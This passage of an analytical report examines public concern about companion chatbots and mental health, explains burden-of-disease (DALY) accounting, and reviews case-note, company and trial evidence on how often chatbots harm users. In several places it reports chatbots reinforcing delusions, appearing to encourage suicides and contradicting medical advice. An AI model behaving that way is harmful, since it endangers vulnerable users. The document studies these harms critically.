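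| Familiarity | Mixed | Half of American adults use chatbots, but the harms are new |
| Catastrophic potential | Low | Victims come to harm one at a time |
| Dread | Mixed | Everyday use is mundane, but the publicised cases are frightening |
| Severity | High in publicised cases | Many of these cases end in death |

On this profile, companion chatbots would score high on unknown risk and in the middle on dread, roughly where the Italian workers put generative AI. Unknown risk matters more for reactions to a single accident than for general ratings of risk, so chatbots should get a moderate rating in an ordinary survey and still provoke a strong reaction when one person dies. That fits the evidence fairly well, since a few publicised cases have attracted much attention from journalists and legislators.

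The profile changes when the victim is a child, because age affects several of the nine qualities even though it isn't one of them. A parent whose child confides in a chatbot did not choose the risk, may not know about it and can't easily control it, and the harm could be fatal. People tend to dread hazards of this kind. A question about "chatbots" covers both this case and that of an adult who uses one to plan meals. If the profile is right, concern should rise sharply when a question mentions teenagers.

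The profile's main weakness is that it can fit almost any result. Delayed effects and poor understanding could explain why people are alarmed, while voluntary use and familiarity could explain why they are calm. Until researchers collect the ratings, the profile is a list of plausible reasons and only a weak test of them.

Perceived-risk research also fails to explain the rise in concern. Between June 2025 and spring 2026, using chatbots did not become less voluntary, and chatbots probably became more familiar. Qualities that stayed the same can help explain why concern is high, or why people reacted strongly to a piece of news, but something else must have changed in those ten months to make concern rise.

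### What changed

News coverage is an obvious possible explanation for the rise in concern. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for reports about particular people who had a mental health crisis around the time they used a chatbot. Their paper, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, identified 71 articles about 36 cases, all published between September 2025 and January 2026, while concern was rising.

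The two coders classed 29 of the headlines as alarmist (emphasising danger, catastrophe or imminent threat), 8 as moral panic and 16 as neutral. Of the 61 articles with a clear enough outcome to code, 40 described a death, as did 19 of the 21 articles about minors. Four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation for what had happened. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 articles, and police or medical records in one. More than half of the articles gave no clear information about the person's psychiatric history.

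The reporting was more careful in other ways. Journalists most often described the chatbot's role as "alleged" (33 of 61 articles) and rarely wrote that it had "caused" the harm (5 of 61). About two-thirds of the articles quoted an expert.

All these figures count articles, so a death that ten newspapers cover counts ten times. They show what a reader was likely to come across, not how often chatbots harm people. Chung and colleagues also didn't measure public concern, so their results can't show that coverage raised it.

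There may also have been no sudden surge in coverage in the autumn of 2025, even though the sample has no article from before that September. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) notes that the media widely covered cases of teenage suicide in both 2024 and 2025. The search was open to anything published since November 2022, but the researchers screened the first 100 results for each query, so they probably missed much of the older coverage.

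Lawsuits seem to play an important part in turning private tragedies into national news. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues point out that a lawsuit gives journalists identifiable people, a structured story and documents such as transcripts. Coverage will then follow the cases that families take to court, which are more likely to involve a death than, say, a year of worsening isolation. This is a clear example of social amplification, with lawyers among those who pass on information about a risk.

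The term "AI psychosis" may also add to public concern. The theory of social amplification predicts that words with strong associations will increase concern, and "psychosis" is such a word. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) mainly criticizes the term because it lumps together conditions that psychiatrists usually keep apart and can make fairly mundane beliefs look like symptoms. The paper also attributes much of the public concern about AI and delusions to prominent cases and the lawsuits against Character.AI, though it offers this as an observation rather than a measurement.

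### Reasonable updating

The same articles could have changed people's minds for good reasons. Before 2025, few people had seen a transcript in which a chatbot appeared to encourage a delusion or a suicide. Clinical evidence was also emerging, including a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Anyone who learned all this should have become at least a little more concerned.

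How much more concerned readers should be depends on probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that chatbots contribute to a significant number of suicides, or odds of 3 to 7. She reads about a death, with extracts from the transcript, and judges that such a story is twice as likely to appear if chatbots do contribute as if they don't. She should double her odds to 6 to 7, or a probability of about 46%.

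The next day she reads another newspaper's account of the same death. If she doubles the odds again, she gets 12 to 7, or 63%. The extra 17 points are a mistake, because the second article contains almost no new information. Chung and colleagues' sample had about two articles for every case, so readers had many chances to make this mistake.

The factor of two is also open to dispute. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and some of them would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. If journalists could find a harrowing transcript among those deaths, the story is nearly as likely under either hypothesis, and the factor should be close to one. The factor should be higher if the transcript shows the chatbot helping to plan the death.

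Media amplification and reasonable updating can therefore occur together. Readers can respond sensibly to a story that reached them because it was unusually dramatic, and then overreact because they keep seeing it.

### Companies, voices and memories of social media

Some of the concern about chatbots may come from distrust of the companies that make them. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 59% of American adults did not trust companies on AI and 67% did not trust the government to regulate it, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). People who expect a company to put growth before safety have a reason to worry about its products even if they haven't heard of anyone being harmed. But such distrust should raise concern about privacy and jobs as much as concern about mental health. News reports also tended to blame the AI system more than the company, with 45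 of 61 articles mainly attributing the harm to how the system behaved and 8 to the company or its design choices.

Another possibility is that people are disturbed by machines that act like humans. The German survey only partly supports this. Respondents disliked the idea of an AI family member but rated its risk below average, at 28.7. An AI that understands emotions was also rated below average, at 29.1, while an AI with its own consciousness scored 51.0.

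A human manner may even reassure the person talking to the chatbot. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) concerns people receiving investment advice from a chatbot. The researchers expected that people who trusted the chatbot's competence would see less risk in following its advice, but they did not predict whether emotional trust would raise or lower perceived risk. If human-likeness calms users and unnerves onlookers, that would help explain why people worry more about other people's chatbots than about their own.

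Memories of social media could also contribute to concern about chatbots. Knox, a researcher quoted by Sony AI, noticed that people discussing AI companions "were trying to reuse the framing used for social media harms", such as privacy, addiction and misinformation. He thinks some of this framing still applies but that it misses what is distinctive about a relationship with a machine. Legislators make the same connection. JCOTS compares chatbot policy with social media policy, which lagged behind the platforms despite growing public concern and evidence of harm to individuals. Court cases have also kept social media harms in the news. In one, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube responsible for a user's distress, which was caused by features designed to be addictive (Stuff, 2026).

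This explanation fits the large rise in concern among young adults, many of whom grew up with social media. Their concern may still be more than an old fear projected onto a new product. If chatbot companies also profit from keeping people engaged, experience with social media is evidence of how those companies might behave. The same age pattern would also appear if young adults had watched their friends use chatbots and disliked what they saw.

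### How to tell the explanations apart

None of the existing polls can separate these explanations, because everything changed at once for everybody. An experiment could. Researchers would write a short news story about a person who has a crisis after months of talking to a chatbot, and vary five details at random:

- the victim is 15 or 45 years old
- the chatbot belongs to a large company or to a charity
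- it has a name and a warm manner, or it is a plain question-and-answer tool
- the story does or doesn't mention earlier harms from social media
- medical records support the family's account, or nothing does

This makes 2⁵ = 32 versions. With 1,600 participants, each version would have 50 readers, but each detail would split the whole sample into two groups of about 800. If around half of the participants said they were very concerned, the margin of error on the difference between two such groups would be about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an effect as large as the rise YouGov measured. If concern depended strongly on the company and hardly at all on the medical records, blame would explain it better than updating.

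To study amplification, researchers would have to survey the same people about once a month and record what news they had seen. People who respond to evidence should become more concerned when a new case or study appears, react little to further articles about an old one, and become less concerned after a reassuring result. If amplification is the main cause, concern should instead rise and fall with the amount of coverage, including repeats. The same participants could also rate chatbots, alcohol, social media and online fraud on the nine qualities, which would replace the guesses in the profile with data.

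### Why the cause of a belief does not settle its truth

If perceived-risk studies traced the whole rise in concern to alarming headlines, that would explain why people believe chatbots are dangerous but would not settle whether they are. Someone who fears a bridge because of a nightmare could still be right that it is unsafe. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

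Psychology can explain why people worry too little about a risk as well as why they worry too much. People tend to worry less about risks that they choose and feel able to control, and the public worried too little about smoking and driving without a seat belt. A psychological explanation is therefore no more reason to dismiss the fears of someone who has read about a teenager's death than to dismiss the confidence of someone who chats to a companion app every evening and feels fine.

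The origin of a belief does matter when it shows that people would have formed the belief whether or not it was true. If Americans would have worried just as much about chatbots that harmed nobody, their worry contains no information about the number of victims and has a factor of one in the odds calculation. A safety team should then leave the polls out of its estimate of how common the harm is and rely on its other evidence, which might well point to a serious problem.

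Some concern about chatbots doesn't depend on how many people they harm. Someone can know that few teenagers have died after confiding in a chatbot and still find it intolerable that a company's product encouraged even one of those deaths. That person hasn't misjudged the risk, so a lower estimate of the death toll wouldn't correct a mistake.

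## How burden-of-disease accounting works

Polls measure how worried people are about a hazard. Measuring the health lost to it requires a unit that counts a death the same whether or not it made the news, and that can combine deaths with years of illness. The usual choice is the DALY, or lost year of healthy life, which comes from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). The project began in 1991, and its first edition covered 106 conditions and 10 risk factors, according to *Global Burden of Disease 2023* (Bhutta, 2025). *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates from the current edition, GBD 2023, for 204 countries and territories.

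### Death and illness in one unit

The total for a disease has two parts, years of life lost to early death (YLL) and years lived with disability (YLD):

DALY = YLL + YLD

The first part is

YLL = *N* × *L*

where *N* is the number of deaths and *L* is the remaining life expectancy at the age of death. If ten people die at an age when they could have expected 50 more years, the loss is 500 YLLs. GBD researchers take *L* from one standard table for the whole world, so a death at 30 counts the same in Chad as in Japan.

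There are two ways to calculate the second part. The incidence form is

YLD = *I* × *D* × *W*

where *I* is the number of new cases in a year, *D* is how long a case lasts on average, in years, and *W* is the disability weight, a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). GBD researchers use the prevalence form instead:

YLD = *P* × *W*

Here *P* is the number of people who have the condition at a typical moment in the year. When a disease is stable, the two forms give the same total. Suppose 1,000 people a year develop depression that lasts six months and has a weight of 0.4. The incidence form gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200 YLDs. At any moment 500 people are ill, so the prevalence form gives 500 × 0.4 = 200 YLDs.

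The incidence and prevalence forms give different yearly totals for a new condition. Suppose that 100 people develop a new 20-year illness with a weight of 0.5 at the start of this year. The incidence form counts all 1,000 YLDs this year, while the prevalence form counts 50 this year and 50 in each of the next 19. For a death, all *L* years enter the accounts in the year it occurs, so GBD figures show the deaths from a new hazard immediately but the disability it causes only gradually.

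### Where disability weights come from

For the 1996 edition, a panel of ten health experts valued 483 health states. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* notes that critics objected to letting such a small group decide for the world. In 2012 Joshua Salomon and colleagues replaced the panel with surveys of the general public, and in 2015 they published revised weights for 235 health states, based on answers from more than 60,000 people.

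The surveys covered Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania, the United States and several European countries, and anyone could answer an online version. According to *The burden of mental disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean region, 1990–2015*, respondents read descriptions of two imaginary people in different states of health and said which one was healthier. Each description used lay language and had at most 35 words.

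These answers only put states in order, but the size of the majority shows how far apart they are. The statistical model (a probit regression) assumes that

share of people who judge A healthier than B = Φ(*s*ʙ − *s*ᴀ)

where *s*ᴀ and *s*ʙ are the severities of the two states and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If respondents split evenly, the two states are equally severe. If 84% choose A, B is one unit more severe, and if 98% choose A, the gap is about two units. A computer finds the severities that best fit all the pairs at once.

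The resulting scale has no fixed point for full health or death, so some respondents also compared a programme that saves lives with one that prevents an illness. If people judge that preventing 2,000 cases of a lifelong condition does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the condition's weight is 0.5.

In the 2015 set, a mild episode of depression has a weight of 0.145, a severe episode 0.658 and acute schizophrenia 0.778. A year of acute schizophrenia therefore counts as slightly more than three-quarters of a year lost, and a year of severe depression counts about as much as four and a half years of mild depression.

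Few people spend a whole year in the worst state, so the average case has a much lower weight. *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026) estimates that 26.9 million people had schizophrenia in 2023 and that it caused 17.0 million DALYs, or about 0.63 per person. The equivalent figures are 0.20 for major depression and 0.12 for anxiety disorders. Anxiety disorders still cause three times as many DALYs as schizophrenia, because about 17 times as many people have them.

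The split between mild and severe cases is a weak point. Hay and colleagues acknowledge that for most conditions it comes largely from a few surveys in Australia and the United States. For some mental disorders, the source is an Australian survey from 1997.

People with several conditions need another adjustment. Someone with severe depression (0.658) and a second illness with a weight of 0.5 would have a total of 1.158, which would make being alive worse than being dead. Researchers therefore multiply the health that remains:

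combined weight = 1 − (1 − 0.658) × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.83

Burden-of-disease researchers reduce the weight of each condition to account for people who have several at once. To estimate how often conditions coincide, they simulate 20,000 people for every age group, sex, place and year, and assume that having one illness does not make another more likely. That assumption is wrong for mental disorders, which tend to occur together, but Hay and colleagues report that tests of it showed little effect on total years lived with disability (YLDs).

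### From a disease to its causes

So far the accounts show how much health depression costs, but not how much of that is due to bullying, say, or alcohol. To find out, researchers combine four inputs for each pair of a risk factor and a health outcome:

- exposure to the risk factor
- relative risk (RR), or how many times more likely the outcome is for exposed people than for otherwise similar people who are not exposed
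- counterfactual exposure, the level at which the risk would be lowest
- the total burden of the outcome

The counterfactual level of exposure is zero for violence, but blood pressure can't be zero, so researchers use an estimate of the safest level instead. The right counterfactual is less obvious for something that also has benefits, such as a chatbot.

The calculation is short when people are either exposed or not. Let *p* be the share of the population that is exposed, and set the risk for an unexposed person at 1. The average risk is then *p* × RR + (1 − *p*) × 1, which simplifies to 1 + *p*(RR − 1). Without the exposure, the average would be 1. The difference is *p*(RR − 1), and dividing it by the actual average gives the share of the outcome that would not have occurred:

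PAF = *p*(RR − 1) / [1 + *p*(RR − 1)]

The burden attributable to a risk factor is its population attributable fraction (PAF) multiplied by the outcome's disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). *Disease burden attributable to intimate partner violence against females* (Flor, Spencer and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the PAF, which adds up the risk over every level of exposure.

In an invented example, 20,000 people in a city have depression at any moment, with an average weight of 0.2, and 50 people a year die by suicide, each losing 45 years of life. Depression therefore accounts for 4,000 YLDs a year and suicide for 2,250 YLLs. One adult in five has been bullied at work (*p* = 0.2), and being bullied multiplies the risk of depression by 1.5 and the risk of suicide by 2.

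| Outcome | PAF | Burden due to bullying |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 9.1% | 9.1% × 4,000 ≈ 364 |
| Suicide | 0.2 × 1 / (1 + 0.2 × 1) = 16.7% | 16.7% × 2,250 = 375 |

Bullying costs the city about 739 DALYs a year. The two outcomes contribute almost equally, although 20,000 people have depression and only 50 die.

Now suppose that bullies pick on people who are already struggling, and that this explains half of the extra risk. The true relative risks are then 1.25 and 1.5, the fractions fall to 4.8% and 9.1%, and the burden falls to 395 DALYs. The formula has no check for this mistake. If a relative risk reflects who gets exposed as well as what exposure does, the estimated burden is too high, even when the disease data are accurate.

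### What the newest figures show

The table gives global figures for 2023. Mental disorders, injuries and alcohol use disorders are causes of ill health, while childhood sexual violence is a risk factor that accounts for part of the burden of those causes.

| Item | DALYs | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 2.80 billion | 1.81 billion YLLs and 990 million YLDs |
| All injuries | 316 million | Includes road injuries and self-harm |
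| Mental disorders | 171 million | Almost entirely YLDs |
| Road injuries | Under 90 million | An upper limit, from their rank |
| Self-harm | About 34 million | People aged 15 and over |
| Alcohol use disorders | 11.6 million | YLDs only |
| Childhood sexual violence | 32.2 million | Effects on people aged 15 and over |

The table's figures for road injuries and self-harm are inferences. Road injuries are outside the top five causes, so they account for fewer DALYs than diabetes, which is fifth with 90.2 million. Flor and colleagues estimate that 6.71 million DALYs make up 19.5% of the burden of self-harm, which implies a total of about 34.4 million. That total fits the number of deaths. *Bridging Three Decades*, an analysis of trends in self-harm, puts suicides at about 700,000 a year, which works out at roughly 49 DALYs each, as much as 75 years of severe depression.

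The alcohol figure is the most likely to mislead because it covers only disability among people with an alcohol use disorder. It leaves out their deaths, as well as the liver disease and crashes that drinking causes in other people. Those are counted under the risk factor "high alcohol use", which ranks ninth among risk factors for men and outside the top 25 for women. At ages 15 to 49, it ranks fifth for both sexes combined. Anyone comparing another hazard with alcohol has to say which measure they are using.

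The estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 127 to 228 million DALYs for mental disorders and from 16.4 to 52.5 million for childhood sexual violence.

### Bullying and childhood abuse as precedents

Researchers include bullying and abuse in burden-of-disease estimates, even though neither need cause physical injury and the resulting illness may appear years later. Among people aged 10 to 24, being bullied ranks sixth among behavioural risk factors. *Major depressive disorders in children aged 5–14 years* attributes 279,528 DALYs from childhood depression to bullying, more than to any other specific risk factor.

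In GBD 2021, the previous edition, researchers linked childhood sexual abuse to two outcomes, depression and alcohol use disorder. *Global, regional and national burden of childhood sexual abuse and bullying* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used that edition and attributed 3.69 million DALYs and 187 deaths among adolescents and young adults to abuse and bullying together. For GBD 2023, Flor and colleagues linked childhood sexual violence to 14 outcomes and attributed 290,000 deaths to it.

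The two death counts are not directly comparable, because the newer one covers everyone aged 15 and over and includes violence before the age of 18 rather than 15. But 141,000 of its 290,000 deaths are from self-harm, which the earlier edition did not include among the linked outcomes. A low figure for a risk factor may therefore mean that few studies have looked for its effects.

The burden attributed to a risk is a fraction of a total, so it can rise because the population grows or depression becomes more common, even if exposure to the risk does not become more common. Lin and colleagues found that the burden of abuse and bullying among the young grew by 45% between 1990 and 2021. But Hay and colleagues' index of exposure to abuse and bullying, which adjusts for the age of the population, was 12.2 in both 1990 and 2023.

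### What it takes to add a risk factor

Researchers first need to define the exposure so that surveys in different countries can measure it in the same way. They then need data on how many people meet that definition. For childhood sexual violence, Flor and colleagues had 460 sources from 141 countries. Next, researchers need at least three studies that link the exposure to each outcome. Hay and colleagues look first for randomised trials and cohort studies, which follow people over time. When those are missing, they use case–control studies, which compare people who are already ill with people who are not.

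Burden-of-disease accounts can leave out a harm when the evidence is too limited, as they do with psychological abuse by a partner. Researchers have not agreed on how to define this abuse, and only four outcomes had enough studies to analyze. Of those, only major depression showed a significant association. Flor and colleagues therefore left psychological abuse out, and the GBD estimate for partner violence covers only physical and sexual violence. Psychological abuse is thus counted as having no burden, although nobody involved believes the true figure is zero.

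For many risk-outcome pairs, the researchers also rate the strength of the evidence from one to five stars. They base the rating on a cautious estimate of the relative risk, taken from the end of the uncertainty range nearest to no effect. That range widens when studies disagree, so a large average effect can still get few stars. The rating doesn't change how much a pair contributes to the total, because the DALY figures use the best estimate of the relative risk.

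Schizophrenia is the second-largest contributor to the estimated burden of childhood sexual violence, at 4.15 million DALYs, with an interval from −1.92 to 13.1 million. The interval includes zero, so the studies are compatible with no effect. Its negative values would mean that abuse protects people from schizophrenia, which is hardly plausible. The estimate for self-harm is firmer because its interval, 2.00 to 12.7 million, excludes zero. Most of the studies are observational, and Flor and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how much observational evidence is enough to establish causation.

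Social media use is not among the 88 risk factors. Hay and colleagues say pooled studies suggest a significant association with symptoms of depression and anxiety, but that the causal direction needs more research, since unhappy people may spend more time online. They add that the effects of social media may be hard to detect by comparing individuals when almost everyone uses it. If a platform changes how a whole school class behaves, a pupil without an account is affected too and makes a poor comparison. They suggest studying whole populations instead, and see an opportunity to do so in Australia's law to keep children under 16 off some platforms.

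### Objections to the accounts

Some critics object that disability weights present value judgements as measurements. Survey respondents judge who is healthier, not who is happier or whose life is going better, so a loss that isn't ill health, such as a lapsed friendship, gets no weight. Defenders can reply that a measure of health is supposed to be narrow, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the DALY total as a measure of everything that matters.

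One set of weights may not suit everybody. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, repeated the exercise in a poor community in Cape Town because they doubted that the global weights represented such places. In Europe, *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* used the same method and descriptions as the 2010 edition of GBD for the health states that both covered. Its weights correlated strongly with the global ones but were slightly lower. Europeans seem to agree with the global sample about which conditions are worse, but to agree less about how bad they are compared with death. A comparison between two mental illnesses is therefore more reliable than one between a mental illness and a cause of death.

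How much to value future years is also a judgement that data can't settle. Early editions of GBD discounted them at 3% a year, which shrinks a loss of 60 years to about 28. Later editions dropped discounting, which roughly doubled the weight of a young person's death compared with a year of illness.

How to classify suicide is also contentious. GBD researchers count it as self-harm, under injuries, and treat anorexia as the only mental disorder that directly causes death. They therefore attribute 171 million DALYs but only 237 deaths to mental disorders, and these totals exclude nearly every suicide.

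Burden-of-disease accounting assigns each death one underlying cause so that the causes add up to the total without double counting. Moving all self-harm, which is counted separately, to mental disorders would raise their share of DALYs from 6.1% to about 7.3%, but this would overstate their share because some people who die by suicide have no mental disorder. Risk factors are a better solution because one risk factor can contribute to several causes. Flor and colleagues' estimate for childhood sexual violence includes both depression and self-harm, and an estimate for chatbots could do the same.

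The shares of disease burden attributed to different risk factors overlap. Hay and colleagues attribute 808 million DALYs to behavioural risks, 507 million to metabolic risks such as high blood pressure, and 445 million to environmental and occupational risks. These add up to 1.76 billion, but the burden attributed to all the risk factors combined is 1.27 billion. The other 490 million is double counting. If a smoker with high blood pressure dies of a heart attack, removing either risk might have prevented the death, so the death counts towards both.

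The shares of a disease attributed to different risk factors can't simply be added together or drawn as slices of one pie. If one risk factor accounts for 40% of cases and another for 50%, and they act independently, removing both would leave 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases. Together they account for 70%, not 90%. Each figure is still correct as the share of cases that removing that risk alone would prevent.

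Social harms are often wrongly assumed to be independent, since a child who suffers one kind of abuse is more likely to suffer another. *Estimating burden of disease attributable to child maltreatment*, an Australian study, avoids this assumption by sorting people into the 32 possible combinations of five kinds of maltreatment and estimating the risk for each combination. This requires a survey that asks the same people about all five kinds. Flor and colleagues had no such global data, so they treated partner violence and childhood sexual violence as independent risks, and a woman who has suffered both can count towards both totals.

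## How often chatbots are known to cause harm

To include chatbots in burden-of-disease accounts, researchers would need to know how many people use chatbots and how many are harmed as a result. The available evidence instead consists of hospital counts of patients whose notes mention a chatbot, company counts of users who show signs of distress, and court records of people who decided to sue.

### Patients whose notes mention a chatbot

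The newest hospital count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched progress notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Raters judged that using a chatbot had made the psychosis worse in 28 of the 73 remaining patients. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

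The headline rate is 28 / 215,712 ≈ 0.013%, but the paper describes the denominator in two ways. In the results, the 215,712 are patients receiving mental health care, while in the discussion they are patients diagnosed with psychosis. The first is far more plausible, since one medical centre is unlikely to have treated over 200,000 people with psychosis in three and a half years. If 5% of the patients had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the rate among them would be 28 in about 10,800, or 0.26%, twenty times as high.

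Neither version gives the risk of using a chatbot, because that would require dividing by the number of patients who used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, but says estimates for patients are largely absent. If a quarter of the 10,800 patients with psychosis used a chatbot, there would be 2,700 users, yet the Vanderbilt notes record use by only 45. That would mean clinicians record very little chatbot use, and they have more reason to record it when it looks harmful. Dividing 28 by 45 would therefore greatly exaggerate the risk, although 28 may well undercount the patients affected.

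Bergson and colleagues write that their rate "converges" with a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the hospital figure covers about 176 weeks. If each of the 28 episodes lasted eight weeks, the number of patients ill in a typical week would be

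28 × 8 / 176 ≈ 1.3,

or about 0.0006% of the total. That is more than a hundred times lower than OpenAI's figure. Both figures could be right, because they count different things in different populations, but neither supports the other.

Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be more vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, clinicians may look harder for a trigger when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, and so be more likely to describe a chatbot as a contributor. All but three of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. The raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new ones in a previously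 healthy person in three.

The Danish review of case notes that found 38 patients with possible harm used a broader definition. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, it covered nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. The researchers searched more than 10 million notes, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings supplied by ChatGPT. They found these terms in the notes of 126 patients. Of the 38 whose notes were compatible with harm, 11 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had an eating disorder. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

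The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total, about five times the Vanderbilt share. But Bergson and colleagues counted only psychosis, and the 11 Danish patients with delusions make up 0.02%, which is much closer. The similarity is weak support for either figure, because clinicians in both places recorded chatbot use only when it came up.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish study, said that his team was "only seeing the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many cases go unrecorded. But counts based on the notes can also be too high, because the notes cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. He would probably count as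 a case in either study, but his episode was substance-induced, and he might have become just as ill without the chatbot.

Collections of published cases cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, because they do not include the total number of users. Sometimes the count of cases is also unreliable. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert commentary as "Case 21" and a review article as "Case 22", so its case count is not a count of patients. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that case reports can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

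### Signs of distress among users

ChatGPT has far more users than any hospital has patients. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The technology newsletter Platformer applied these shares to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025, and got 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the others. The three numbers can't be added up, because some users belong to more than one group.

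None of these figures counts people whom ChatGPT harmed. A woman who has been planning suicide for months and mentions it to ChatGPT is counted even if the conversation persuades her to call a friend. Distress is also common in any large population. About 27 million people have schizophrenia, around 0.3% of the world's population. That share is more than four times the 0.07% OpenAI found for psychosis and mania together. The comparison doesn't suggest that chatbots protect anyone, because many people with schizophrenia don't use ChatGPT and those who do may show no signs in a given week. But OpenAI could have found the same 0.07% even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

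Detection errors are another problem. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false positives in order to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose that 500 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them, and wrongly flags just 0.03% of everyone else, will flag

500 × 0.8 + 999,500 × 0.0003 ≈ 400 + 300 = 700 users,

or 0.07%. In this invented example, three in seven of the flagged users are false alarms, and the detector still misses 100 real cases.

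A weekly share also gives little information about the yearly total, which could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show signs every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people each week. A share that stayed at 0.07% all year would be equally consistent with a stable group of chronically ill users and with a large number of brief crises.

ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* states that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from a test in which the new model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers. It warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so multiplying 9% by 1.2 million users would not give a meaningful estimate.

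OpenAI's later figures mostly measure how much people use ChatGPT. Its February 2026 update gave no new estimates of the share of users in distress. Applying the old shares to the larger number of users would assume that neither the users nor the model had changed, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates "may change materially". In October 2026 the company said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% chat for over three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The 2% figure is more informative than the average, because dependence is more likely among the heaviest users, and the average can stay low even if a small group uses the chatbot for hours.

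The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations comes a little closer to measuring harm, because Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that a conversation had distorted a user's beliefs or actions, as well as for conversations that might do so. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These are shares of conversations rather than people. If 1,000 users have 100 conversations each, a rate of 0.048% means 48 conversations, which could involve 48 people or only one.

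The table compares four of these figures. They look alike, but no two have the same kind of numerator, denominator and period.

| Source | What counts as a case | Out of | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Chatbot use that made psychosis worse | Patients in mental health care | 3 years 4 months | 0.013% |
| Aarhus University | Notes compatible with psychiatric harm | Psychiatric patients | 2 years 9 months | 0.07% |
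| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | One week | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that a user's beliefs became distorted | Claude conversations | One conversation | 0.048% |

### What trials can detect

Randomised trials assign treatments by chance, so comparing the groups can show what would have happened without a given treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce emotional dependence. Voice initially seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text,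 but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can compare styles of chatbot but cannot show whether people would have been less lonely without one. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned condition, but worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more. The second result is a correlation, even though it comes from a trial, because lonely people may have talked to the chatbot for longer.

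*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has the comparison group that the larger trial lacks. For 21 days, its 183 participants either chatted daily with Replika or played word games. The researchers also set out to test whether lonely people and those with mental health problems were more susceptible to any social effects. A trial with about 90 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations, but it could easily miss an effect a quarter of that size. An effect that small might still matter across millions of users.

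Rare, severe harms are far harder to detect. Suppose that none of the 981 people in the larger trial had developed psychosis. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at 3 divided by the number of participants, so the true rate could still be as high as

3 / 981 ≈ 0.3% over four weeks.

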